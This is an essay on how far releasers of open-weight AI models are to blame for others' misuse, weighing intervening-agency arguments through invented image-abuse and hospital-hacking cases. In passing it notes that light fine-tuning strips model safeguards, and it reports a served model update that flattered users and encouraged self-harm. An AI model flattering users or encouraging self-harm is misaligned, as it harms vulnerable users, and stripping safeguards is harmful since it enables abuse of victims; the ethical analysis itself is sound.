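# Moral responsibility of open-weight releasers for enabling others' wrongdoing

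## What releasing weights involves, and what it means to be to blame for another's act

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, run and alter. The releaser, meaning the organisation or person who publishes it, cannot choose who downloads it, and some people use it to do harm, such as making sexual images of people without their consent or breaking into computer systems. How much blame falls on someone who supplies the means for another person's wrong is an old question in ethics and law, usually argued over examples such as guns and getaway cars. Open weights are a difficult new case because the releaser supplies everyone at once, usually for free, and cannot take back downloaded copies.

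### What a downloader can do

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A large model has billions of them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, someone who has the weights can run the model on their own or a rented computer, study it, change it and pass it on. Releasing only the weights is less than programmers usually mean by "open source". Most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and training code, so a downloader can use and alter the model but could not rebuild it from scratch.

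Fine-tuning, which means further training on a small, chosen set of examples, is the alteration that matters most here. People fine-tune models to handle minority languages or write up medical notes. The same procedure undoes safeguards, the measures that make a model less able or less willing to help with harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which fewer than 100 examples were enough to reverse training meant to make a model forget dangerous material. Filters that check requests and answers from outside the model are even easier to remove, because whoever runs the model can leave them off.

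Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that not everyone can do this, because running and fine-tuning the largest models takes a lot of computing power and skill. But they explain that this offers limited protection, since one skilled team can remove the safeguards and republish the model, and an ordinary user then only has to download it.

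### What the releaser gives up

The alternative is to serve the model. The developer keeps the weights on its own computers, and users send requests through a website, an app or an API (a channel for requests from other software). The developer can then update safety filters, monitor how people use the model, cut off a user or shut down the service. Anthropic, for example, screens requests to its closed models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can close accounts, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news site's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. A developer loses all of these powers when it publishes the weights, as Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*.

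*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it served itself. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. OpenAI also published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when the paper was written. If that model had turned out to have a similar fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but it could not have made them switch.

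Both sides of the public argument over open weights accept that developers cannot control weights after releasing them. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues that open models become harder to control as they grow more capable because nobody can revoke or update the weights after release, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). One might discount his argument because Anthropic sells access to closed models, but the companies that signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter in favour of open weights, also concede this loss of control.

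Hosting sites can take a model down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates removal as a significant barrier to casual misusers but a weak one to determined people, who can find a copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studied the forum 4chan, where users swap image models adapted to make sexual pictures. It found that 98.7% of the models shared there came through one public site, which works as an archive for models that other hosts have removed.

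The contrast with served models is easy to exaggerate, however, because served models are misused too. Nvidia's reply to the critics, quoted by Axios, was that the risks of misuse "are not unique to open systems". *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) recounts that in December 2025 users of the social network X got Grok, a closed model, to produce thousands of sexualised images of women and girls. The difference is that a closed developer can intervene, though it may do so late or badly.

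A developer can also release a model in stages. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for the Chinese developer Z.ai, describe how the company released its model GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners tested it first, then access widened to an API, and the full weights came last. A staged release gives the developer time to find problems while it can still keep the weights private. Once the weights are released, the developer cannot take them back.

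A company that serves a model has to decide how to handle misuse account by account, while a releaser mostly decides once, before knowing anything about the particular users. Nearly everything a releaser might be blamed for therefore happens at or before publication: what went into the training data, which tests it ran, what it did about the results, and whether it published the weights at all.

### From the releaser to the victim

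Other people usually come between the releaser of an open model and the person who uses it to harm someone. Tse and colleagues list adapters, who modify the model, then hosting services, then developers who build applications on it.

Ding and colleagues trace the route in most detail for sexual images, counting 11 kinds of technology along it. It starts with training data. Some widely used image collections contained pornography and intimate pictures that the people in them had not agreed to share. Developers trained models on such collections, and some of these models, including Stable Diffusion and Flux, had open weights. Other people fine-tuned the open models into tens of thousands of variants for making sexual images, mostly of women. Developer platforms host the models and variants. App makers add a simple interface, so a person with no technical skill can upload a yearbook or social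 media photo and get an "undressed" version within minutes. That person may then post the picture on a general platform or a site made for such images. Search engines, app stores and advertisers help customers find the apps, and payment companies handle the transactions.

Most of the adapted models in the 4chan study were small add-on files built to reproduce one person, and about 65% of the add-ons were based on just two models, SDXL (a version of Stable Diffusion) and Flux. A handful of releasers are therefore at the start of the chains leading to thousands of separate wrongs, several steps removed from each. Everyone who later adapts a model, builds an app with it or uses it is a possible intervening agent, meaning a person whose free choice comes between someone's earlier act and the harm.

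Casper and colleagues observe that long chains like this, which often cross borders, make it harder to work out who is accountable. Tse and colleagues treat it as an open question who is responsible when someone modifies an open model for harmful purposes. Responsibility is hard to assign partly because altered copies are hard to trace, and partly because people use "responsible" in several senses without distinguishing them.

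### Two cases

Two invented cases will help to keep the meanings apart.

In the image case, a company releases a model that makes realistic pictures. Its safeguards are weak. The model refuses some requests for nudity, but a few hours of fine-tuning removes those refusals. Users make sexual images of real people, including a woman whose former colleague sends the pictures around her office.

In the hacking case, a company releases a strong coding model that programmers use to find and repair flaws in software. Criminals use it to find flaws in a hospital's network, lock the patient records and demand a ransom, and the hospital has to turn ambulances away.

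Neither company wants the harm or knows of the wrongdoer or the victim. The cases differ in what each company could have done to prevent the harm while still releasing the model. An image model can be useful without being good at generating nudes of real people. In the hacking case, the dangerous and useful skills are nearly the same, and Casper and colleagues consider it an open problem whether filtering the training data can separate offensive hacking from defence.

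### Cause, responsibility, blame and liability

Someone who asks whether the coding company is "responsible" for the attack on the hospital may have any of four things in mind.

They may mean that the company helped to cause it. A person causes an outcome when something they do contributes to it, even if they are in no way at fault. For example, a man who has a seizure and knocks a candle onto his neighbour's rug, setting it alight, has caused a fire.

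He is not morally responsible for the fire, though, because he did not act freely during the seizure. To be responsible for an outcome is to be connected to it in a way that makes praise or blame possible. On most accounts, this requires a causal contribution, an act that the person performed freely, and some ability to foresee roughly where the act might lead. The coding company acted freely, and it could hardly claim that it had never considered that criminals might use its model.

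A person can be responsible for a harm without being to blame for it. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a patient's life is fully responsible for the loss of the leg but deserves thanks for it. Blame also depends on what the person had a duty to do, what they knew and what they were trying to achieve. If publishing the model was the right decision given what the coding company knew, a defender of the company can therefore agree that it bears some responsibility for what happened at the hospital but deny that it did anything wrong.

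Someone is morally liable for a harm if they can fairly be made to bear the cost of preventing or repairing it, whether or not they are to blame. Parents pay for a window their child breaks, even if they could not have stopped the ball. Similarly, somebody might think the coding company blameless but still think it should help pay for the hospital's recovery, perhaps because it profited from the release and the criminals cannot be made to pay. The hospital's loss is a definite sum, so whatever one party pays reduces what the others owe. It is far from obvious that blame also comes in a fixed quantity, and some of the disagreement about releasers depends on whether it does.

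### Levels of fault

Blame also varies with a person's state of mind. The usual scale comes from the *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, which distinguishes acting purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* ranks hurting someone on purpose as worse than doing so recklessly or negligently. Moral philosophers make similar but less tidy distinctions. Four versions of the image company illustrate the differences.

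A person intends a result when causing it is their "conscious object", as the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *General requirements of culpability* puts it. That statute uses "intentionally" where the Code uses "purposely". An image company would act intentionally if it published the model so that users would humiliate a politician it disliked. It would act knowingly if it had no such aim but was practically certain that users would make sexual images of real people. It would be reckless if its testers warned of a substantial risk of this and its managers read the warning but published anyway without a good reason. It would be negligent if nobody there considered the risk, when any reasonably careful developer would have.

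In both cases the releaser does not want the harm, which rules out intention but no other level on the scale. A real releaser is harder to place on that scale than the definitions suggest. A company whose model is downloaded millions of times may be practically certain that somebody will misuse it, yet not know who, when or against whom. It is debatable whether this is the kind of knowledge that makes a person more blameworthy. Recklessness is also hard to establish, because the Code's definition covers only unjustifiable risks. Nobody can call a release reckless without first deciding whether its benefits were worth the danger.

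### Doing, allowing, enabling and complicity

Philosophers also sort cases by how a person is connected to the harm. To do harm is to bring it about. To allow harm is to fail to stop it when one could. To enable harm is to make it possible or easier, by supplying a means or removing an obstacle. To be complicit is to be blameworthy for contributing to another person's wrong.

Releasing weights seems to be a clear case of enabling, though writers define enabling differently. Serving a model can also involve allowing. If the coding company had kept its model on its own computers, watched the criminals attack the hospital and left their account open, it would have allowed the attack as well as supplied the means. A releaser is seldom in that position, because it has no account to close by the time of the attack. This could be seen as an excuse, or it could be held against the releaser, who chose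 to give up the power to intervene.

Nearly all the writing by philosophers and lawyers on cases like these addresses two questions. The first is whether the wrongdoer's free choice reduces or even removes the releaser's blame. The former colleague and the ransom gang knew what they were doing, and nobody made them do it. The second is whether a releaser's duty goes further than the law. A company could comply with every statute that applies to it and still do wrong by publishing the weights. A court also needs a defendant it can reach and a connection it can prove, and both are often missing once copies have spread across several countries.

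## The view that the wrongdoer's free choice ends the releaser's responsibility

The ransom gang chose to attack the hospital, and nobody at the coding company suggested the attack or took a share of the money. On one long-standing view, the company is therefore not responsible for the attack. On this view, when someone freely decides to do wrong with a thing that another person supplied, responsibility lies with the one who decided and not with the supplier.

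### The voluntary intervention principle

The best-known version comes from the Oxford legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, who wanted to describe how judges, and people generally, trace a harm to whoever caused it. Their principle, quoted in *Accountability and Intervening Agency* (Bazargan-Forward, 2016), is that a second person's "free, deliberate and informed" intervention normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility, as long as the two were not acting together and the second intended the harm or recklessly risked it.

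In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, Michael Moore, a legal philosopher critical of the principle, lists the conditions under which English and American courts apply it. The later actor must be a responsible person, so not a small child or someone very drunk. They must act without coercion and for motives that the first person did not supply. They must also be seriously at fault, which usually means they intended the harm; carelessness is not enough. The ransom gang meets all these conditions, and so does the former colleague who sent the pictures round the office.

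One of Moore's examples shows how far the rule extends. A man plants a bomb against a prison wall to free some inmates, practically certain that the blast will kill a guard on the other side. He lights the fuse and leaves, but the fuse goes out. A passing stranger relights it for the pleasure of watching the explosion. Under the standard legal doctrine, the bomber did not cause the guard's death, even though the guard would have lived if the bomber had not planted the bomb. If the rule can relieve the bomber of responsibility for the death, a company that published a useful coding tool seems to have a very good case for being relieved of responsibility for its misuse.

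English courts have applied the rule to suppliers too. In *Kennedy (No 2)*, a man supplied heroin to an addict, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the supplier had not caused the injection, because an informed adult of sound mind had decided on it. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on causation in the criminal courts, calls it strange to treat an addict craving his next fix as a model of free choice. The supplier's case also differs from the releaser's, because the addict risked his own life, whereas the woman in the image case had no say in what happened to her.

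### Why a free act might break the chain

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Hart and Honoré's theory in three steps. They start from the ordinary idea that a cause is something without which the harm would not have happened. This test is too broad on its own, since a forest fire needs oxygen as well as a match. So they count only free and informed human acts and freakish coincidences as causes, and treat all other conditions as background. Finally, they hold that a free act starts a new causal chain, so if another free act comes later, the earlier one becomes a background condition too.

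Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrate this with fire. If a breeze fans a small fire into a large one, the breeze is only a circumstance, and whoever lit the small fire still caused the large one. If another person pours gasoline on the flames, that person has intervened. On this account, the published weights are part of the background to the attack on the hospital.

The theory rests on a claim about human action. When a stone breaks a window, earlier events made the stone move. The gang, however, weighed up reasons and could have decided against attacking, so the cause of the attack seems to be the gang themselves rather than anything that happened to them beforehand. Bertram (2005), in *Jimmy Doyle on human agency*, discusses an essay on the 2005 London bombings in which the philosopher Jimmy Doyle argued that the cause of a free act is always a person and never an event. According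 to *Novus Actus and Beyond*, the criminal lawyer Glanville Williams drew the practical conclusion that only the last person to make a free choice, together with any accomplices, bears responsibility for the result. Williams proposed this as a rule about who should answer for behaviour, and he accepted that scientists can study what influences it.

The rule has obvious moral appeal. Blaming the coding company can seem to treat the attack as something that just happens when conditions are right, rather than something the gang chose to do. It could also spread blame very widely. The gang probably learned about networks from a textbook, and few people would want to hold its author responsible for the attack.

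Kadish (1997), in *Reckless Complicity*, attributes this appeal to an ethic of individualism, on which the wrongs that others might commit should not restrict a person's freedom to act lawfully. He summed up the accompanying view of action as "human actions cause, they are not caused". On this view, someone who chooses to join in another person's crime can be as much to blame as that person, but otherwise each person alone is responsible for what they do.

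Kadish explains the view sympathetically but says that he does not find it rationally convincing. He calls its source "a bit mysterious" and guesses that the view may be a product of evolution, like the urge for revenge. His doubt is a problem for anyone who rests a releaser's defence on the principle. The intuition is widespread and the law reflects it, partly for separate policy reasons, but neither fact shows that it is correct.

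### Responsibility and control

Programmers have a version of the view that does not depend on any theory of free will. Dries Buytaert, founder of the free and open-source website-building system Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that each person is responsible for the choices they control. Anyone can copy Drupal and run a fraudulent website on it. The site's owner controls what the site does and is responsible for the fraud, and the Drupal project is not responsible merely because the owner used its code. When someone privately reports a security flaw in Drupal, the project keeps it quiet until a fix is ready and then tells site owners to upgrade. The project controls this process, so it would be responsible for handling it badly.

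Buytaert divides up control over open-weight AI in the same way. The model's developer controls training, testing and the decision to release. A hosting site controls its security checks and what it tells people about a model's origin. Whoever builds a product with the model controls what data and tools it can reach and whether a person must approve its actions. Users control whether they deliberately misuse it.

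This principle is more plausible than Hart and Honoré's, but it protects releasers less. Several people can control different choices that lead to the same harm, and Buytaert accepts that they may share responsibility for it. One of his comparisons is with American bars, which in many states can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. Courts also convict drunk drivers, so they evidently regard the drivers as responsible even when the bar is liable too. This weakens the reply a strict follower of Hart and Honoré might give, that the customer was too drunk to choose freely.

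Buytaert also concedes that nobody might have any real control after a developer published a model that greatly helped people cause a catastrophe, by which he means harm on the scale of mass casualties. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open model had crossed that threshold. He uses the point to say when a government should block a release, but as a point about responsibility it is hard to confine to catastrophes. The image company also loses control at publication, and it too could choose beforehand how easily its model would produce nudes of real people.

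Some open-source programmers assign blame according to whether a tool is good or harmful overall. One contributor to the programming language Python asked several of its core developers about this at a conference and described their attitude online. If a user does harm with a tool that is good overall, the user is to blame. If the tool is consistently or mostly harmful, its makers are to blame as well, which is why many maintainers avoid projects useful mainly for surveillance or weapons. A handful of conversations is weak evidence of what programmers in general believe. Still, this attitude differs from the voluntary intervention principle, because the users of a surveillance tool choose just as freely as the users of a good tool. If makers are responsible for harm done with the surveillance tool but not with the good one, it must be the good tool's value that excuses them rather than the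 user's free choice.

### Are free acts uncaused?

The claim that nothing but the agent causes a free act is hard to reconcile with ordinary knowledge. Bertram points out that economists and psychologists constantly explain one person's actions by another's, and that historians write books on the causes of the First World War. Very few philosophers would deny this influence. Bazargan-Forward notes that even among those who think free will is incompatible with determinism, nearly all accept that one person's act can affect what another considers when deciding.

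Even if Doyle is right that the gang's decision had no earlier cause, the attack still needed the model as well as the decision. An uncaused step between an act and a harm does not seem to end the responsibility of the person who acted. A person who wires a bomb to a device that fires at random is a murderer if the bomb kills someone, even if nothing caused the device to fire at that moment.

In the comments on Bertram's post, the economist John Quiggin objected that on Doyle's view Osama bin Laden could not be responsible for the attacks of September 11, since other people flew the planes. Doyle replied that "we are responsible for more than we cause". On this view, someone who incites a crime does not cause it, but bears some responsibility because they culpably make it more likely. This concession may save Doyle's theory of action, but it means the theory no longer works as a defence for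 releasers. Even if the coding company did not cause the attack on the hospital, it could still be responsible for what happened there if publishing the model culpably made the attack more likely.

Moore's *Causing, aiding, and the superfluity of accomplice liability* (2007) lists the appeal to intervening causes among "some bad reasons" for thinking that accomplices do not cause the harms they help with. According to Kaiserman's *Against Accomplice Liability* (2021), Moore holds that anyone who helps another person to cause an outcome also causes it. Moore adds in his encyclopedia entry that in law causation often fades gradually, as when Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon becomes too remote to matter, whereas Hart and Honoré's theory allows only for sudden breaks. Someone who accepts Moore's view could still say that a releaser several steps from the victim is a minor cause of the harm, but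 not that the releaser is no cause at all.

Court decisions do not fit the principle very well either. *Novus Actus and Beyond* gives the example of a gunman who uses a hostage as a shield. A police officer shoots at the gunman and kills the hostage. The criminal courts treat the gunman as having caused the death, even though the officer fired deliberately and a civil court may find the shot negligent.

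The article prefers the philosopher Joel Feinberg's rule that the more expectable a person's reaction is, the less it separates the earlier actor from the result. Feinberg also held that an act belongs more fully to the second person when they needed very little prompting. Sexual misuse of an open-weight image model is highly expectable, which counts against the company. But the former colleague presumably needed little encouragement, which makes the act very much his own. The act can be fully his and still be something the company should have expected.

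### The keys in the bulldozer

Two cases from Bazargan-Forward illustrate the difficulty. In the first, a construction company employee carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight, and a vandal takes it for a joyride and wrecks some property. In the second, the employee forgets to lock the parking brake on a night when gales are forecast, and the wind pushes the bulldozer into the property.

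Leaving the keys was careless because somebody might take the bulldozer. If a vandal's free choice always ended the employee's responsibility, the event that made the act negligent would also excuse it, which most people would find odd. Bazargan-Forward argues that if the vandal escapes, the owners of the wrecked property can fairly demand compensation from the employee, as they could if the wind had caused the damage. His cases therefore show that the employee remains responsible despite the vandal's choice, but he leaves open whether the vandal's involvement makes the employee's conduct any less bad than in the wind case.

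A defender of the principle could concede that the employee is to blame for being careless, but deny that he is to blame for the damage, which is the vandal's responsibility. This would let people criticise a reckless release while denying that the releaser has any responsibility for what users do. But it makes the owners' demand for compensation from the employee hard to explain. If he bears no responsibility for the damage, they have no more claim on him than on a colleague who left the keys in another bulldozer that nobody stole.

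Bazargan-Forward gives another case that is closer to publishing weights, because the supplier does not pick the recipient. A man who wants to get rid of his guns throws them out of his car window while driving through a high-crime neighborhood. Someone picks one up and commits a murder. If the only way to prevent the murder were to harm someone other than the murderer, it would be fair to impose much more harm on the man in the car than on a passer-by. A releaser can object that the man's conduct was pointless, whereas an open model does a great deal of good. This objection is serious, but it relies on the benefits of release, not on the murderer's free choice.

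One can even argue that the wrongdoer's free choice makes the enabler's conduct worse. Kadish compares two coaches of a pistol team. One sets up target practice too near a footpath, and a stray bullet kills a walker. The other picks a safe site but knows there is a substantial risk that a student will use the practice to shoot a man he has threatened, and the student kills him. If the chance of a death was the same, someone who cares only about consequences will find the coaches equally culpable. But someone who thinks a murder is worse than a fatal accident may conclude that the second coach took the worse risk. Kadish does not think this makes the coach a murderer, but the comparison suggests that another person's choice to do the harm is not always a mitigating circumstance.

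### Whether further choices make the harm unlikely

A more modest defence of releasers relies on probability rather than on claims about free will. The more people who must make a bad choice before a harm occurs, the less likely the harm is. Someone at the start of a long chain of such choices therefore takes a smaller risk than someone at the end, and taking a smaller risk is less blameworthy.

Suppose that leaving the keys in the bulldozer raises the chance of a joyride by 10 percentage points, and that a joyride raises the chance of damage by 50. The employee then imposes a 5% risk of damage and the vandal a 50% risk. The employee's risk is the product of the two increases, so it is smaller than the vandal's whenever the first increase is below 100%. The risk falls further if more people have to act before the harm occurs. If four people in a row must each make a choice that they are only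 50% likely to make, the chance that all four do so is about 6%. Kadish agrees that with enough people in between, the risk becomes too small for the first act to count as reckless.

Low probability is some excuse, but it isn't what people respond to when they excuse someone because another person intervened. Kadish imagines a driver who takes a car with bald tyres and bad brakes over a mountain road in winter, skids and kills a hitchhiker. The accident also required a rainstorm, a sudden frost and a hitchhiker at the roadside, and nobody thinks better of the driver because each of these made it less likely.

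The first person's risk is not always smaller, either. Bazargan-Forward gives a counterexample that a referee suggested. In it, someone's act creates a 95% chance that one stranger will do something dangerous and a 5% chance that a second stranger will do so instead. The first stranger's act would have a 95% chance of causing harm, and the second's only 5%. The risk of harm is therefore 90.25% through the first stranger and 0.25% through the second (the article mistakenly gives 0.0025%). The second stranger turns out to be the one who acts, and the harm occurs. That stranger took a 5% risk, while the person who enabled the act took a risk of about 90%.

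Mass release defeats the defence more thoroughly, because the multiplication applies to one chain at a time and a releaser starts millions of them. Suppose that 5 million people download a model, and that each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of seriously misusing it. Each then has a 0.999999 chance of not doing so, and the chance that none of them does is 0.999999 multiplied by itself 5 million times, or about 0.7%. The chance of at least one serious misuse is therefore about 99.3%, and the expected number is five. With 100,000 downloaders, the chance of at least one would be under 10%.

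These numbers are invented, though the number of downloads is realistic for a popular model such as gpt-oss-120b. Real downloaders are also not independent. Many downloads are repeats by the same people, and wrongdoers share methods, so misuse probably comes in clusters. Clustering makes it more likely that no misuse happens, but it also means more misuse when there is any, so the expected number is still five.

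A releaser in this position cannot claim that misuse was unlikely, but that does not settle whether the release was wrong. A company that sells 5 million kitchen knives can be just as sure that someone will use one in a stabbing, and few people think it should stop selling them. Near-certainty of some harm is a reason to weigh that harm against the benefits and to ask what the company could have done to reduce it.

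### The wrongdoer as the worse offender

These objections don't imply that the coding company is as bad as the ransom gang. Most obviously, the gang meant to hurt the hospital and the company did not. Bazargan-Forward thinks another difference would remain even if both had the same intentions and took equal risks. The vandal turns the employee's mistake into a contribution to a crime the employee wants no part of, and so exposes him to a demand for compensation. The employee does nothing comparable to the vandal, because leaving the keys gives the vandal an opportunity to steal but cannot make him do it. The vandal therefore wrongs both the owner of the property and, to a lesser degree, the employee.

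On this reasoning, the ransom gang wronged the coding company as well as the hospital. It sounds strange to count the company as a victim, and stranger still to count an image company whose managers ignored their own testers' warnings. Bazargan-Forward answers that a person can be wronged and still be in no position to complain. His example is the man who threw his guns out of the car, whose complaints would be hypocritical. The argument is ingenious, though in practice the difference in intention probably accounts for most of the gap.

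Bazargan-Forward allows that differences in intention, risk or excuse may leave the enabler more accountable than the person who does the harm. For example, a 13-year-old who uses an app built on the image company's model to "undress" a classmate has done something wrong, but has an excuse that the company's managers lack.

Buytaert's point about control also holds as a limit on what anyone can ask of a releaser. By the time of the attack, the coding company had no account to close, so it can be held responsible only for what it did up to publication. Similarly, the employee could not have stopped the vandal at midnight, when he was at home in bed, but he could have taken the keys with him when he left work.

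## The view that the releaser can be fully responsible for what others do

The employee who left the keys in the bulldozer still owed the property owners something after the vandal drove it away. Some philosophers go further and hold that a person can be as much to blame for someone else's free act as for their own. In *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, Blomberg (2023) argues that a person can be "fully" to blame for another's act, meaning that they have no excuse and deserve blame in proportion to the badness they intended and foresaw. The person who performs the act can also be fully to blame.

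### Testimony and Lone Killer

Blomberg compares two stories in which Stringer wants Mouzone dead. The characters are borrowed loosely from the television series *The Wire*.

In Lone Killer, Stringer aims a handgun at Mouzone, knowing that a shot has a 0.8 probability of killing him. Stringer fires, and Mouzone dies.

In Testimony, Omar, a notorious robber, believes that his partner died in an accidental fall. Stringer knows that Mouzone murdered the partner. He also knows Omar well enough to be sure that, if he tells Omar the truth, there is a 0.8 probability that Omar will decide on revenge and kill Mouzone. Stringer tells Omar for that reason. Omar could resist the desire for revenge, but he freely decides to kill Mouzone and shoots him.

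Under the voluntary intervention principle, Omar's decision relieves Stringer of responsibility for the killing. Blomberg knows of no legal system that would convict Stringer in Testimony, but he thinks Stringer is as much to blame for the killing in that case as in Lone Killer.

His argument starts with what a person controls directly. In Lone Killer, Stringer directly controls only his decision and the movement of his finger, which Blomberg calls basic actions. Once he has pulled the trigger, the rest depends on nature, and a passing bird could stop the bullet. Stringer is responsible for a basic action if he does it freely, knows what he is doing, understands its moral significance, is capable of feelings such as guilt and indignation, and acts on his own desires rather than ones that somebody implanted by bypassing his reasoning. He is to blame for it if the act is also wrong and shows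 ill will, indifference or a lack of concern. Blomberg claims only that these seven conditions together are enough for blame, and allows that some may not be necessary.

To extend responsibility from the finger movement to the death, he adapts a principle from the philosopher Carolina Sartorio. If a person is responsible for an act that causes an outcome, and intended and foresaw that it would do so in roughly the way it did, then the person is responsible for the outcome too. The person is also blameworthy for the outcome if, in addition, the act was blameworthy at least partly because the person intended and foresaw that outcome. The words "roughly the way" exclude flukes, such as a shot that misses Mouzone but startles a driver into running him over.

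This explains why Stringer is to blame for a killing in Lone Killer and not just for moving his finger. The same reasoning applies to Testimony, where his basic action is moving his lips and tongue. He speaks freely, knows what he is doing, and intends and foresees that his words will lead to Mouzone's death through Omar, which they do. None of the conditions depends on whether he brings about the death by means of a gun or a person. Anyone who thinks Stringer is less to blame in Testimony therefore needs a further condition that he fails to meet there.

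The argument assumes that people can be responsible for results that depend partly on luck. Some philosophers deny this and hold people responsible only for their own choices. But their view would not help a releaser much. It implies that the ransom gang is not responsible for the diverted ambulances either. The coding company would also still have to justify its choice to publish.

### Objections from free will and control

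One candidate for the missing condition comes from Doyle's claim that no event causes a free act. If Doyle is right, Stringer's words could not have caused Omar's decision. Blomberg replies with a case in which Stringer poisons Mouzone's food while Omar holds the antidote. It is up to Omar whether the poison kills Mouzone, but if Omar does nothing, Stringer's act is still a cause of the death. Omar's freedom also does not make him unpredictable, since someone who knows his character and values can make a good guess at what he will do.

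A better objection concerns control. A fired bullet won't turn back, but Omar might if he saw a police car outside Mouzone's house. Some philosophers conclude that Stringer has too little control over the result to be fully responsible. Blomberg replies with the example of a murderer who kills with Rube Goldberg machines, complicated contraptions in which every small step has to go right. The slightest change would save the victim, yet the murderer is fully to blame if he can foresee that the machine will work. Blomberg thinks a sturdy causal connection matters only because it usually makes the result easier to foresee.

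Even if sturdiness matters in itself, mass release can make the connection between a release and harm sturdier. The release's connection to the attack on this particular hospital is fragile, because the ransom gang might have given up for any number of reasons. Its connection to some attack or other is much sturdier, because other criminals have the model too. Blomberg notes that a causal connection can be robust in this way when several people might carry out the act.

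Another objection is that Stringer's responsibility in Testimony is lesser because it derives from something he did earlier. A drunk driver is responsible for running people over mainly because he was responsible for getting drunk, and most people think he is less bad than a murderer. Blomberg agrees, but thinks the driver is less bad because he was only reckless. If he had got drunk in order to lose control and kill pedestrians, nobody would think better of him just because he made the crucial choice earlier. This is a good defence of the verdict on Stringer, and it also implies that a releaser could be less to blame if they were reckless about the harm rather than intending it.

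### Releasers who do not want the misuse

Blomberg concentrates on people who intend someone else's wrong because those cases support his thesis best, but few releasers intend the wrongs that others commit with their models. He says much less about people who bring about another's wrong recklessly or negligently. He finds it plausible that they are responsible and to blame for it, but "less than fully", and he does not say how much less.

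An ordinary releaser differs from Stringer mainly in intention. It does not want the misuse it foresees, and Blomberg's rules for passing on responsibility and blame require intention as well as foresight. Probability has little to do with the difference. In the earlier example of 5 million downloads, the chance of at least one serious misuse was about 99.3%, so a releaser with those numbers foresees misuse more confidently than Stringer foresees the murder, which has a probability of 80%.

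Blomberg offers his rules as sufficient for responsibility, not necessary, so a releaser who merely foresees misuse may still be responsible for it on other grounds. Sartorio's original rule requires only foresight. If she is right, an image company that is practically certain its users will make sexual pictures of real people is responsible for those pictures when they do.

Blame is harder to establish, because a person can be to blame for the results of an act only if they are to blame for the act itself. The image company's managers read their testers' warnings and published the model anyway, although they could have made it much worse at producing nudes without spoiling it for other purposes. That looks like wrongdoing, and it shows indifference to the women in the pictures. On Blomberg's account, the managers are probably to blame for what the former colleague did, though less than he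 is. If nobody at the company had considered the risk, the managers would resemble a doctor in an example that Blomberg takes from the philosopher Holly Smith. The doctor carelessly fails to tell a colleague that a standard treatment harms premature babies, and he uses it. She is to blame for what he does, even though she meant no harm. But her colleague is innocent, so the example does not show how her blame would change if he had done wrong deliberately.

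The argument does not establish that the coding company acted wrongly in publishing a model whose useful and dangerous skills were so hard to separate. If publishing was the right decision, the company is not to blame for the attacks, however clearly it foresaw them. It bears some blame for the attack on the hospital if publishing was reckless, and the gang's free choice does not cancel this.

Suppose instead that the image company publishes its model because it wants users to make pictures that humiliate a politician it dislikes, and they do. On Blomberg's view, the company is as much to blame for those pictures as if its own staff had made them, even if it had no contact with the users. He gives a similar real-life example of people who reveal the identity of a convicted criminal or an activist online so that strangers will attack that person.

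The company would be fully to blame only for what it intended and foresaw. If Omar had killed Mouzone with a brutality that Stringer had no reason to expect, Stringer would not be to blame for the brutality. Likewise, the company would not be fully to blame if a user unexpectedly went on to blackmail the politician, or if users made pictures of other women whom it never meant to harm. A company can therefore be fully to blame for some of the wrongs that result from a single release and partly to blame for others.

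### The pie fallacy

Companies that jointly produce an AI product have an obvious motive to treat responsibility as something they can hand to one another. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* describes how a firm that builds on someone else's model may attribute a fault to the model, while the model's developer attributes it to the way the firm used the model. In 1985, the philosopher Michael Zimmerman objected to a common assumption behind such disputes, that responsibility is like a pie of fixed size, so that the more people are responsible for an outcome, the smaller each one's slice. Alex Kaiserman, who later developed the criticism, calls this the pie fallacy.

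The fallacy is easiest to see in cases that don't involve money. If two people independently do something that would each have been enough to cause a death, neither can claim that the other's act halves their own responsibility. Kaiserman's explanation is that a person's degree of responsibility depends only on facts about that person, the outcome and the connection between the two. Other people can change those facts. For example, someone who secretly gives a man a drug that makes him uncontrollably violent reduces the man's responsibility for what he then does. But the man is less responsible because he has lost control of himself, and he would be no more responsible if he had taken the drug by accident.

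The two firms in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) could therefore each be right that the other is responsible. Blaming the coding company also does not excuse the ransom gang, though people sometimes fear it would. Responsibility, unlike compensation, is not a fixed amount to be divided among the parties.

### What can reduce a releaser's responsibility

Rejecting the pie does not make everyone equally responsible. Kaiserman thinks responsibility for an outcome varies along three dimensions.

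The causal dimension is how much the person's act contributed to the outcome. The agential dimension is how much control the person had over the act. A kleptomaniac who compulsively steals a watch causes the owner's loss but is not responsible for it. The epistemic dimension is how well the person could foresee the outcome. Someone who walks her dog on a bright day is not responsible if lightning kills it.

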